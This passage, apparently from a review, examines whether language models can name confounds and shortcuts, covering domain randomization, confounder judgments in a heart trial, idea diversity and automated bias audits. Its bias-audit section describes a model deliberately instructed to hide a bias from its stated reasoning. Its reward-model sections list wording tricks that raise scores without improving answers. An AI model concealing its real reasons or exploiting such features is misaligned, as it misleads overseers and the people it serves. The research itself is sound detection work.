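Both designers considered the same two things and disagree only about their importance. Eureka's prompt restricted GPT-4 to variables already in the environment's code. Eureka also selected its rewards over repeated rounds of training, so they reflect what worked in the simulator as well as GPT-4's initial proposals.

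The rewards in DrEureka follow human suggestions closely. GPT-4's final reward for running has five terms, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. The human-written reward has a counterpart to each, plus seven other terms. The task description had also asked for all five. The same is true of the four terms in its reward for turning the cube. GPT-4 multiplied the five running terms, whereas the human designers added theirs, but it did not come up with a new consideration.

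Eureka's experiments with human-written starting points fit this pattern. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a human reward to improve, it produced a better reward than either the human's or the one it wrote from scratch, even if the human reward was poor. They suggest that designers usually know which variables matter, which is mostly common sense, but are less good at turning them into a reward. If so, a model's main advantage would be in writing the reward rather than naming the variables. But this hypothesis concerns variables that belong in the reward. Confounds are harder to identify because a designer has to think of things that seem unrelated to the task.

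### Choosing from data instead

Other methods choose what to randomize from the robot's behaviour, without prior knowledge from text. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) trained a separate program to look for difficult simulation settings. The robot acts in both the default simulation and a randomized one, and a classifier predicts from its behaviour which one it was in. The program earns a reward when the classifier is right, so it moves towards settings that change what the robot does. As the robot learns to handle those settings, its behaviour in the two simulations becomes harder to tell apart, and the program shifts to other settings.

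In a simulated moon landing, the program first concentrated on strong engines and then, once the robot had mastered those, on weak ones. On real robot arms, the method did as well as uniform randomization or better, and its results varied less. It can also expose a badly chosen range. When Mehta and colleagues first allowed very weak engines, the program kept proposing settings in which a safe landing was almost impossible, and they had to narrow the range themselves. But the method varies only the parameters it is given, so it would not have found engine strength if that had been left off the list.

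Trials in the target environment can also guide the choice. Vuong and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which tests several settings and draws the next batch from near the most successful ones. Ma and colleagues compared DrEureka with this method and with Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of which settings work. Each method could train and test 16 robots on the track. Starting from the feasible ranges, the cross-entropy method reached 1.46 metres per second and Bayesian optimization reached 1.28, compared with DrEureka's average of 1.66. Sixteen trials are few for a search over 13 parameters, so this mainly shows that GPT-4's physical knowledge helps when trials are scarce. More trials might have favoured the other methods.

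None of these methods can add a parameter, and the theory of domain randomization shows why that matters. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, treat a simulator as a set U of possible environments, one for each combination of parameter values. The real world is an environment M\*. They measure the cost of training in simulation by

Gap(π) = V\*(M\*) − V^π(M\*),

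where the first term is the best score anyone could achieve in the real world and the second is the score of the trained robot, π. Under certain conditions, they prove that this gap grows much more slowly than the length of the task, provided that the robot can remember what has happened so far and adapt to it.

The proof assumes that M\* belongs to U, meaning that some combination of parameter values matches the real world. If every environment in U has the coin at the right-hand end, a world with the coin elsewhere lies outside U, and the guarantee no longer applies. Better parameter ranges or a better search within U would not restore the guarantee.

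### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent robotics work has automated the choice of ranges further, but people still seem to write many of the lists of what to randomize. Automatic domain randomization widens each range once the robot performs well enough within the current one, and *Physical AI* (2026) describes it as automating only part of the design. *ADEPT* (2026), a system for training dexterous robots, widens some of its ranges this way but starts from a fixed table of parameters such as mass and friction. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulation framework, lets users randomize friction, gravity, mass, textures and lighting, among other things. The options a framework offers probably influence what designers consider, just as a simulator's documentation influenced DrEureka's list.

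Using a foundation model elsewhere in a system doesn't necessarily change this. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses models that process both images and text, but it randomizes a short, conventional list of factors, namely joint stiffness, joint damping, and noise in the robot's observations and actions. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomization outside robotics, to AI agents that use software tools. It derives its factors by analogy with robots, with noisy text in place of sensor noise and temporary software errors in place of faulty motors. This is a quick way to get a list, but it may miss factors specific to software that have no counterpart in robotics.

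A model that writes the simulation's code, instead of filling in ranges, could extend the menu, for example by making the coin movable or the ball soft. Ma and colleagues cite earlier projects in which language models helped design training environments, though they note that people still made the choices specific to real-world transfer. Neither Eureka nor DrEureka shows whether such a model would identify the right changes, because neither scored its language model on factors that the designers had left out.

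A recent experiment suggests a way to do this. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares five factors in the training of robot arms: background, lighting, distracting objects, table height and camera position. Each helped on its own, but table height and camera position brought the largest gains, both in unfamiliar simulations and on real robots. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues had kept table height fixed. An experimenter could give a model the other four factors and the simulator's code, ask what is missing, and count how often its answers include table height. A model might succeed only by recalling the published result, but one that failed would be unlikely to find factors that nobody has published.

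## Model proposals set beside human proposals

People are bad at noticing what a list of causes leaves out, even when they know the subject. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Their tree for a car that won't start had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a box labelled "all other problems". Some college students saw the whole tree, while others saw it with three branches missing. All of them estimated how many of every 100 failed starts belonged to each branch and to the box.

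Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing failures into the box. Students who saw the whole tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% in the box, but they put only 14.0% there. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, also give figures for a second pruned tree and for professional mechanics:

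| Who, and which branches were missing | Put under "other" | Should have put there |
|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. The mechanics did a little better than that. With the same three branches missing, their "other" category should have grown by 38.1 percentage points and grew by 15.5, about two-fifths of the correct amount, compared with about one-sixth for the students. But they still overlooked more than half of what was missing, and the groups were small, with 13 mechanics in one and 16 in the other.

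In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree, with some causes left off, also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

The participants were judging someone else's list, which is easier than writing one. A designer also judges someone else's list when she reads a simulation framework's table of parameters or a language model's proposals. Some of the effect may be reasonable, because a reader can assume that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes. That assumption is unsafe for a list of confounds, because its author may have missed the same confounds as the reader.

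The students didn't think of a faulty ignition, though presumably they would all have recognized it as something that can stop a car. A comparison between models and people therefore has to specify whether it measures the ability to think of causes or the ability to recognize them.

### Newspapers and their readers

The argument that models inherit human omissions depends on people writing about roughly the things they think of. Slovic and colleagues describe evidence for this from an unrelated subject, causes of death. College students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. Combs and Slovic then counted how often two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States reported deaths from the same causes.

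Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the newspapers printed more than three times as many articles about accidents. The participants' estimates showed a similar distortion. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, and homicide killed more than diabetes. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number of deaths the newspapers reported. With the true death rates held constant, the correlation was 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other.

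A language model trained only on those newspapers would probably make the same mistakes as their readers. Training it on both newspapers would hardly help, since the numbers of deaths they reported from each cause correlated at 0.97. Slovic and colleagues warn that the newspapers may have shaped people's opinions or merely reflected them. Either way, the model's training text would match the readers' opinions.

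However, a real model is trained on public-health statistics as well as newspapers, and most newspaper readers have not read those statistics. The study is about people's estimates of how common a danger is, and a designer can fail to think of a confound that she would rate as common if somebody mentioned it. The study supports the general link between what people write and what they believe, but not a specific prediction about lists of confounds.

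### Three expert lists from one heart trial

Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, compared language models with experts on confounding. They used the Coronary Drug Project, a large trial of drugs for men who had had a heart attack. Among the men given a placebo, those who took it as instructed died less often than those who did not. A placebo should have little or no effect on survival, so most of the gap must come from other differences between the two groups, which epidemiologists call confounders. The problem resembles a confound in training, because taking the pills is correlated with survival but does not cause it.

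Researchers have needed several attempts to find these variables. In 1980 the trial's researchers adjusted for the confounders they had identified, which reduced the difference in death rates only from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points. Reanalyses in 2016 and 2018 reduced it to 2.5 points, partly because they used better statistical methods. In 2024 another group of experts added more variables and removed some they considered unnecessary.

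Huntington-Klein and Murray gave GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the names of 172 variables. In the *direct* version of the prompt, they described the situation and asked whether a variable was a confounder. In the *indirect* version, they asked separately whether the variable affected a patient's decision to take the medicine and whether it affected the patient's chance of dying. GPT-4o and Claude answered each prompt ten times, and o1-preview answered each once.

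The prompts did not name the trial, because the researchers wanted a test that would apply to studies nobody had written about. But GPT-4o and Claude had evidently both learned about the trial from their training text, since both mentioned the placebo group without a hint when asked about confounders in the Coronary Drug Project.

The models were encouraged to reason before answering the direct question, and their answers differed between groups of variables:

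| Variables | Examples | How the models answered |
|---|---|---|
| On the 1980 list | Age, smoking, angina | Mostly accepted them |
| Added in 2016 | Heart drugs and diagnoses recorded during follow-up | Only GPT-4o accepted as many as half |
| Added in 2024 | Alcohol use, depression, education | Accepted 53–63% |
| Removed in 2024 | Blood pressure, cholesterol, white blood cell count | Accepted them far more often than the additions |
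| On none of the lists | Blood type, hair loss, number of children | Accepted them more often than the 2016 additions, except GPT-4o |

The first four rows look like what a prior learned from text would produce. Every variable that the experts removed in 2024 had been on the 1980 list. The models' proposals therefore tended to match the 1980 list even where later experts had changed their minds. The models' training data may have included the 1980 paper or commentary on it, or the models may have learned only that blood pressure and cholesterol matter in heart disease.

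But the 2016 additions are a poor test of whether models miss obscure confounds. All ten are drugs or diagnoses already on the 1980 list, measured during follow-up instead of at the start, so a model that rejects "digitalis at follow-up" has not overlooked digitalis itself.

The 2024 additions are more informative, because the 1980 list contained nothing about depression, education or employment. The three models accepted 53–63% of these new variables, compared with an average of 59–72% of all 172 variables, so they showed no particular tendency to correct what earlier researchers had omitted.

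### Saying yes to nearly everything

The indirect questions made the models accept far more variables, at least in the case of Claude and o1-preview. Huntington-Klein and Murray report that Claude accepted 80–86% of the variables that experts had selected, but also 65–74% of those that experts had rejected. (Claude's average over all the variables was 89.5%, so these ranges probably count only the ones it accepted in all ten runs.)

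A "yes" from Claude was therefore weak evidence. Claude was only about 1.1 (0.80/0.74) to 1.3 (0.86/0.65) times as likely to say "yes" to a selected variable as to a rejected one. If half the variables on a list of candidates are confounders, a "yes" from Claude raises the probability that a variable is a confounder from 50% to between 52% and 57%.

The scoring may have contributed to this. A variable counted as a confounder if the model classed it as at least statistically related to both taking the pills and dying, even if the model classed it as having no causal effect. Among men with heart disease, most medical facts are likely to be somewhat related to the risk of death.

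A different prompt could make a model reject too many variables. When GPT-4o had to answer the direct question without reasoning first, it never accepted more than half of the variables in any group. Huntington-Klein and Murray conclude that a model's apparent success depended mainly on how readily it answered "yes", and much less on its ability to tell confounders from other variables.

The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same direct question ten times, Claude and GPT-4o each gave the same verdict every time for only about two-thirds of the variables. Reordering the multiple-choice options changed how the researchers classified 36.7% of the variables for Claude and 65.7% for GPT-4o. For 16.3% of the variables, GPT-4o went from always accepting to never accepting, or the reverse.

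None of this proves that the experts were right wherever they disagreed with the models, as Huntington-Klein and Murray acknowledge. Their group of 60 non-confounders includes some variables that support the models' side, such as the number of cigarettes a patient smoked per day, although smoking is on all three expert lists. It also includes swollen ankles and shortness of breath at night, which are common symptoms of heart failure, and heart failure is also on all three lists. A model that accepts these as confounders is not obviously wrong. But Huntington-Klein and Murray argue that the models' inconsistency makes it less likely that they had found something the experts missed. This seems right, because an answer decided by the order of the options can't reflect much knowledge about the variable.

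The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may distinguish the groups better. Huntington-Klein and Murray designed their code so that others could repeat the test. But a good result from a new model would need careful interpretation, because its training text might include the 2024 list.

### Recognition and listing

Every question in this study named the variable, so a model never had to think of depression itself. A person or model proposing confounds has to come up with it from a description of the study. The experiment therefore tested recognition. The students in the fault-tree experiment would probably have shown the same ability if someone had pointed to the missing branches.

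Recognition also makes coverage too easy. A model that accepts all 172 variables has perfect coverage of the expert lists but does not help the researcher choose among them. Coverage is harder to inflate with an open list, because the proposer has to produce each entry. For the same reason, a proposer's open list and its answers to yes-or-no questions can miss quite different variables. A model might accept education in every run and still never list it, or list it first and then reject it when the options are reordered.

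In three large studies from 2026, models did come up with their own ideas. The ideas were for research projects and consumer products, so the results apply to confounds only by analogy. But the studies measured how varied the ideas were and how closely they resembled human ones, which the trial study could not do.

### Research ideas from the same reading

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) took its human ideas from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and helped to identify four to eight earlier papers it built on. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed a new idea. Another model classified the human and model ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they used, with seven categories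 for each.

Between 47.1% and 64.2% of the models' ideas started from the observation that two areas of work were disconnected and needed connecting, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. The method in 22.5–38.7% of the models' ideas was to combine or unify existing approaches, compared with 5.1% of human ideas.

Chen and colleagues measured breadth with normalized entropy,

H = −(1/log 7) Σ p_c log p_c,

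where p_c is the proportion of ideas in category c. H is 1 if the ideas are evenly spread over the seven categories and 0 if they all fall into one. For the kind of gap, it was 0.926 for people and between 0.550 and 0.758 for the models. The models came closer to people in their choice of method, where their scores ranged from 0.723 to 0.879 and the human score was 0.920.

They also calculated that 40.0% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ideas would have to address a different kind of gap to match the human distribution. Bridging made up 52.2% of the model's ideas and 12.1% of people's, and this 40.1-point excess accounts for the whole difference apart from rounding. No other kind of gap was noticeably more common in the model's ideas than in people's. At the level of these categories, then, the model proposed one familiar kind of idea too often, rather than exploring kinds of problem that people neglect.

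When Chen and colleagues let the small model Qwen3-8B reason before answering, its share of bridging ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, moving it further from the human distribution. They also gave two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, but neither model moved closer to the human distribution.

Chen and colleagues reduced each idea from people and two of the models to a single sentence and recorded its main verb. The verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of the models' sentences and 2.35% of the human ones, and "decouple" in 0.21% of the models' sentences and 2.33% of the human ones. To name a confound, a designer has to notice that two things occur together and ask what would happen if they were separated. If models generally tend not to separate things, they may also be poor at naming confounds, though a prompt that explicitly asks for confounds might overcome this tendency.

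The prompt may have contributed to the bridging, because it told models to look for gaps across the earlier papers, but Chen and colleagues report that the preference persisted with other prompts. The human ideas had also passed peer review, while the models' ideas came from a single attempt. Researchers, too, may think of many bridges and abandon most before publication.

### Ideas that people had later

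*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict some of the work that people later publish. Six models searched the literature of four research areas as it stood at the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026. Two of the models had finished training before 2026, so their training data could not have included any of those papers.

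Zhong and colleagues summarized every proposal and paper in five parts, including the problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, a search program found the five most similar proposals, and a language model judged which parts matched. The score gives more weight to parts that rarely match between human papers.

Even human papers do not match one another closely, scoring between 10.5% and 13.9% when compared with other 2026 papers in their area. The models' proposals averaged only about 18% of this human level, and no model reached half of it in any area. The proposals did slightly better at citing the same earlier work, reaching about 26% of the human level.

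The models' proposals matched the problems in human papers more often than the approaches. In machine-learning systems, one of the four areas, Llama 4 Scout matched the problem in 7–12% of the human papers but the approach in only about 1%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the problem in 1–2% and the approach in almost none. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since human papers also share problems more often than approaches. If the pattern holds for confounds, a model will often identify a general risk, such as a robot failing in a new room, without naming the factor to vary.

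The four newer models may have been trained on the 2026 papers, but they reached only 14% of the human level for ideas, compared with about 26% for the two models from before 2026. Zhong and colleagues also had two models generate as many proposals as there were human papers in each area, up to 17 times as many as before. The number of matches rose slowly, then levelled off far below the human level.

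A model proposal that matches no human paper could be a good idea that people have missed. To look for such ideas, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven experienced reviewers to rate 192 documents, half human papers and half model proposals, without telling them which were which. On average, the models' unusual ideas scored lower for expected success. On a scale from 0 to 100, proposals with a human counterpart scored 54, which was 15 points below the papers they matched. Proposals without a counterpart scored 47, which was 26 points below the human papers that no proposal had matched.

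However, reviewers labelled the model proposals "AI-generated" in 86% of reviews, compared with 39% for human papers, and this suspicion may have lowered some scores. But one reviewer mistook a Claude Haiku 4.5 proposal, which had no human counterpart, for a published paper and gave it 75 overall, well above the human average of 49.

### Product ideas

Models can look much stronger if people judge their ideas one at a time. In 2021, fifty MBA students proposed products costing at most $50 for college students. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 of these ideas with 200 from GPT-4. Half of GPT-4's ideas came from a prompt that included successful examples from earlier classes. College-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

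The average purchase probability was 40.4% for the human ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas when it was given no examples, and 49.3% when it was given examples. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best ideas. Another group of raters scored the human ideas slightly higher for novelty, at 40.6% compared with 36–37% for GPT-4's.

But GPT-4's ideas were far more similar to one another. Terwiesch and colleagues converted each idea into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between vectors, which is higher for ideas with more similar meanings. Average similarity was 0.221 within the human set, 0.414 for GPT-4 without examples and 0.428 with them. Most of this gap remained after a language model rewrote every idea, so wording alone does not explain it. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalyzed data from three earlier studies of creativity and found that the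 models' ideas were less diverse in all three.

Terwiesch and colleagues then asked how many of the human ideas a model would reach if it produced more ideas. For each human idea, they found the closest idea from GPT-4o, a later model, and measured the distance (one minus their similarity). The average distance was 0.546 with 100 model ideas and 0.478 with 1,000. They stress that the improvement showed no sign of stopping. Still, ten times as many ideas reduced the average distance by only an eighth, and the distance for the human idea that was hardest to reach fell by 7%. Some of the students' ideas seem to be far from anything the model tends to produce.

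Missing those ideas may not have mattered much in this market, since the further a human idea was from GPT-4's nearest idea, the less people wanted to buy the product. The same reasoning does not apply to confounds, because one that few people think of can do as much harm as a well-known one.

### Narrower, different, or both

A model that produces only the most common human ideas will miss most of the confounds a human designer misses, but one that proposes different ideas may identify some that the designer overlooked.

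The three studies suggest that models propose a narrow range of ideas and also miss some that people propose. Chen and colleagues found that a model stayed within the categories people use and concentrated on one of them. Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4's ideas were repetitive and that some human ideas were far from all of GPT-4's.

*IdeaTaste* comes closest to separating how varied a model's proposals are from how closely they match human ones. When the model K2 Horizon could choose its own subject within machine-learning systems, its ideas scored 48.6% for diversity, compared with 85.0% for the human papers. When Zhong and colleagues assigned each proposal a topic, diversity rose to 82.8%, but the score for matching human ideas rose only from 0.94% to 1.19%, compared with the human level of 13.56%. The model's narrow range therefore depended largely on the prompt, though assigning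 topics did little to make its ideas resemble human ones.

This is mildly encouraging for a designer who wants new entries for her list, because a model given varied prompts need not repeat what people would have said. The reviewers' low opinion of the unmatched proposals also matters less to her than to a research laboratory. A poor research idea can waste months, whereas an irrelevant factor usually does little more than make training somewhat harder. She can therefore tolerate many poor suggestions if a few others name confounds she would have missed.

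The differences between model and human proposals could also be a disadvantage for a designer. A model whose proposals rarely resemble what people later discover would probably have missed any given confound that they do discover. A low match with human papers is no evidence that the model's unusual suggestions include other confounds that matter.

All three studies also compared a single model with many people. The human product ideas came from fifty students, and the research papers from thousands of teams with different training and equipment. One student writing 200 product ideas alone might have repeated herself as much as GPT-4 did, and Terwiesch and colleagues cite evidence that people's ideas become less novel with repeated practice. A model can have a wider range than one engineer writing a list alone, even if its range is narrower than a research community's.

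### Scoring open lists

None of these experiments asked designers and models to list confounds and then scored both lists against confounds discovered later. The Coronary Drug Project could be used for such a test. Epidemiologists who don't know the trial could stand in for the designers, and the test would check both lists for depression, education, alcohol use and the other factors missing from the 1980 analysis.

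This trial also allows a check that does not rely on expert opinion. Since a placebo should hardly affect survival, adjusting for a good list of confounders should remove most of the 13.1-point difference in death rates. An experimenter could adjust for each list with the same statistical method and compare how much of the difference remained. She could only adjust for variables that the trial recorded, so a list would get no credit for including a valuable variable that the trial did not record. And because models' training data includes material about the Coronary Drug Project, a model's good score could partly reflect recall.

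## Systems that propose shortcuts from data and then test them

A language model that lists confounds from a task description can draw only on what it learned from text, and its list doesn't show which confounds matter. Several recent systems also show the language model some data, then test each proposed confound on the system trained for the task. A designer can then accept a long list of doubtful suggestions, because the tests will remove most of the bad ones. But the tests can't find confounds that the language model didn't propose.

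### From thirty inputs to a tested bias

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for features that influence a language model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasons. They had seven models from 2025 reason in writing before deciding whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students.

A program first groups the inputs, such as CVs, into ten clusters by meaning and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 inputs and lists concepts that might influence a decision. It isn't given any of the decisions, so its concepts are guesses based on example inputs. For each concept, o3 also writes one instruction for adding it to an input and one for removing it. GPT-4.1-mini follows these instructions to produce pairs of inputs that should differ only in that concept, and GPT-5.2 rejects concepts whose edits change too much else.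 For the CVs, o3 proposed 260 concepts and this check rejected 167. Some of those may have been real biases that the system couldn't isolate.

The model under test then decides on both versions of each input. Most decisions stay the same, and McNemar's test uses only the ones that change. Let b be the number of inputs that the model accepts only with the concept, and c the number that it accepts only without it. If the concept has no effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, so b and c should be close. The test statistic is

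(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a large value is unlikely to arise by chance. For example, the model QwQ-32B accepted 4.0 percentage points more CVs with Spanish ability than without it, over 1,175 pairs. The published p-value, the probability of so large a difference if Spanish had no effect, is 6 in 10 million. Together these figures imply that b was nearly 70 and c about 20.

The system also drops any concept that appears as a stated reason in more than 30% of the cases where the model's decision changed. This suits the study's purpose of finding hidden influences, but a designer would also want to know about the stated ones. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested English proficiency on the CVs, it raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than any bias the system reported. The system filtered it out because 79% of responses mentioned it.

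Across the three tasks and seven models, the system reported 52 biases, with an average effect of 3.4 points. Most concerned gender or race, and these consistently favoured women and minority applicants. Karvonen and Marks had already found both kinds of bias by hand in the same CVs. Three other findings were not in their study:

- Spanish ability helped job applicants with QwQ-32B.
- English proficiency helped loan applicants with three models, by 2.1 to 4.8 points.
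- A formal tone helped loan applicants with two models, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

### What was new, and to whom

Arcuschin and colleagues describe the three findings as previously unknown biases in these models, which is a more modest claim than it may sound. Karvonen and Marks were studying demographic bias, so the absence of Spanish from their results doesn't mean that they tried to think of every possible bias and missed this one. Arcuschin and colleagues found the biases involving English proficiency and formal tone in loan applications they had generated themselves, which no earlier analyst had examined.

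None of the three ideas is obscure. A person asked what might wrongly influence a loan officer could easily mention an applicant's grammar, and people had surely written about the effects of grammar and tone long before o3 was trained. The prompt also helped by asking o3 to imagine a "malicious or biased human" and to pay special attention to factors that should not matter, such as protected attributes.

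The effect of Spanish ability may partly be a rediscovered effect of ethnicity. In a follow-up, Arcuschin and colleagues added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to CVs and tested four other models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. They suggest the models were responding to an ethnic or cultural association as well as a language skill, though none of these results survived their correction for multiple tests.

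The study therefore shows that a model can propose testable biases that one group of researchers had not tested. It doesn't show that people would have missed them, because nobody gave the same 30 inputs to human proposers. Recruiters and loan officers could do the task in an afternoon, and comparing their lists with o3's would show whether o3 named any biases that they did not.

A sample of thirty inputs can also miss rare features. If a feature appears in 2% of CVs, a random sample of 30 will contain no example of it 55% of the time (0.98³⁰), although choosing from different clusters should help a little. Results vary between runs too. In five runs on the loan applications with Gemma 3 12B, the system found a gender bias every time, English proficiency and formal tone four times, and a bias towards minority ethnicity twice.

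### Planted biases that the system had already named

To test their system, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants without revealing this in its reasoning. They planted biases on 20 concepts, each in two directions, such as favouring men and favouring women. The system detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%) and got the direction right every time. In another 40 cases, they told the model to state its bias openly, and the system correctly filtered out all of them.

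The 85% measures how well the system's later stages worked, not its coverage. According to the appendix, Arcuschin and colleagues drew the 20 concepts from the list that their system had already proposed for the same loan applications, so every planted bias was one that o3 was known to be able to name. All six misses came from the filter, which wrongly judged that the model had cited the concept.

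Measuring coverage would require someone other than the proposer to choose the planted concepts, as happens in some audits of whole models. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the system will not test a bias that the language model does not propose, and they suggest adding proposals from human experts.

### Patterns written as executable tests

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) asks a language model for patterns written as short pieces of code. Its main test uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. By 2019, researchers had found that such data contains unintended clues. Contradictions often include words like "never", and a sentence implied by another often repeats its words.

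The proposer reads 5,000 examples in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns. One pattern is that more than half of the words in the shorter sentence also appear in the other. Because each pattern is code, a computer can check it on every example, without asking a language model to judge whether the pattern is present. The number of candidates falls in stages:

| Stage | Patterns left |
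|---|---|
| Proposed | 625 |
| After removing duplicate descriptions | 395 |
| After checking and repairing the code | 301 |
| After merging patterns that pick out similar examples | 172 |
| Selected after statistical tests | 10 |

The statistical tests check whether a pattern is correlated with one of the labels, first in one part of the data and then in a separate part. A classifier trained on the data may not rely on that correlation, so Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o edit sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label. If the classifier's confidence in the label associated with the pattern fell significantly, they concluded that the classifier relied on it.

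They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that people often train as classifiers. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The largest effect came from sentence pairs with more than two words in common. When they removed this overlap, BERT became 15 percentage points less confident that one sentence implied the other.

The tenth pattern had the strongest correlation. Pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second had about ten times the odds of being contradictions. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a classifier doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this example is less clear, because removing the pattern lowered confidence by 7.4 points, about as much as removing some of the patterns that passed. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the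 test may have had too few examples.

UNMASK recovered the clues already documented in MNLI, including word overlap and negation. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which shortcuts each one used. Known shortcuts are useful for checking whether the method works, but papers about them were probably in the proposer's training text, so it may have recalled them as well as seen them in the data.

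Their second dataset, CivilComments, gives better evidence about coverage. It contains online comments, some of them toxic, and people had labelled which of eight identity groups each comment mentioned. UNMASK did not use these labels, yet its ten patterns covered every group except male and female. Someone who knew about bias in toxicity classifiers would probably have named gender, as the people who labelled the data evidently did.

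Three of the ten patterns had no counterpart among the identity labels: frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot". They were new only because the labels were meant to cover only identities. Insults are also part of what makes a comment toxic, so relying on them is hardly a shortcut.

Looking at the data in this way finds things that simpler methods miss. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by their statistical association with toxicity, the top ten were all insults, and none referred to an identity group. They also found that BERT's accuracy on its worst group was 59.0% with no correction, 65.1% after a correction based on statistically untested patterns from a language model, and 71.8% after one based on UNMASK's patterns. With a different correction method, the single words did better than UNMASK's patterns (69.3% to 66.0%).

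Ravuru and Srivastava say that the system cannot express shortcuts that depend on topic, style or meaning, because it writes patterns as code. When they applied it to a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, none of the 95 candidates in one category passed. They could not tell whether that category contained no shortcuts or only ones that their code could not describe.

### Starting from mistakes

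A system can also start from a model's actual errors rather than from guesses about what might go wrong. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models that judge which of two answers is better. It began with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A "teacher" model rewrote the worse answer in each pair to exploit one of these biases. When the judge wrongly chose the rewritten answer, it had to explain its choice and then elaborate on the explanation. The teacher read these explanations and proposed further biases, which joined the list for the next round if they passed a test.

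The system accepted between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges. One was "novelty bias", a tendency to overrate unusual information. These counts are hard to trust because the test was very weak. The teacher rewrote the worse answers in about 600 pairs to exploit a candidate bias, and the candidate passed if the judge's error rate rose at all. With no test of statistical significance, a candidate with no real effect would pass nearly half of the time. The judge with the most accepted biases, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was also the weakest, with an error rate of 48.6% before any rewriting, which is close to guessing.

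Many of the new biases may also have just been length bias. In a separate check on two judges, rewriting raised the error rate from 24.9% to 46.4% for one and from 34.7% to 54.7% for the other. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to roughly their original length, the error rates fell to 27.9% and 36.1%. They point out that these rates were still above the original ones, whereas cutting answers that had only been made longer brought the rates below the original ones. Still, the cuts removed most of the increase, though they may have taken out some of the biased content along with the extra length.

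*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score answers and are then used to train chatbots. A language model, the "explainer", reads one high-scoring answer and one low-scoring answer and names features that might explain the difference. Another model adds each feature to the low-scoring answer and removes it from the high-scoring one. A feature passes only if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers then train the explainer to prefer the kind of explanation that passed.

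On one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. Fifty pairs of answers scored by another reward model yielded six features that might raise a score without improving the answer. One was more assertive wording, and another was a precise statement of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence". A designer who listed "confidence" as a factor without looking at real scores might have varied it from hesitant to certain and missed the second. After further training against such features, this reward model's score on a test of resistance to superficial tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

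In both systems, however, a language model names the cause of a mistake. Lai et al. tried three teachers on the same Llama judge and found 9, 19 or 29 biases depending on the teacher. He et al. took their explainer's first training examples from GPT-4o, trained it partly on data about known tricks, and later used GPT-5.5 to group and filter the features. The reward model's feedback selects among the explainer's suggestions, but a model trained on text produces them. If that model has no word for a cause, or generates a more familiar cause first, it may describe the mistake as one people already know about.

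### Findings without names

Some methods avoid this problem by not using words. Ravuru and Srivastava describe work by Sohoni and colleagues, who cluster a classifier's internal representations of its inputs and then train it to do better on the clusters where it does worst. Another method trains a classifier twice, giving more weight the second time to the examples it got wrong the first time. Both methods can weaken a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

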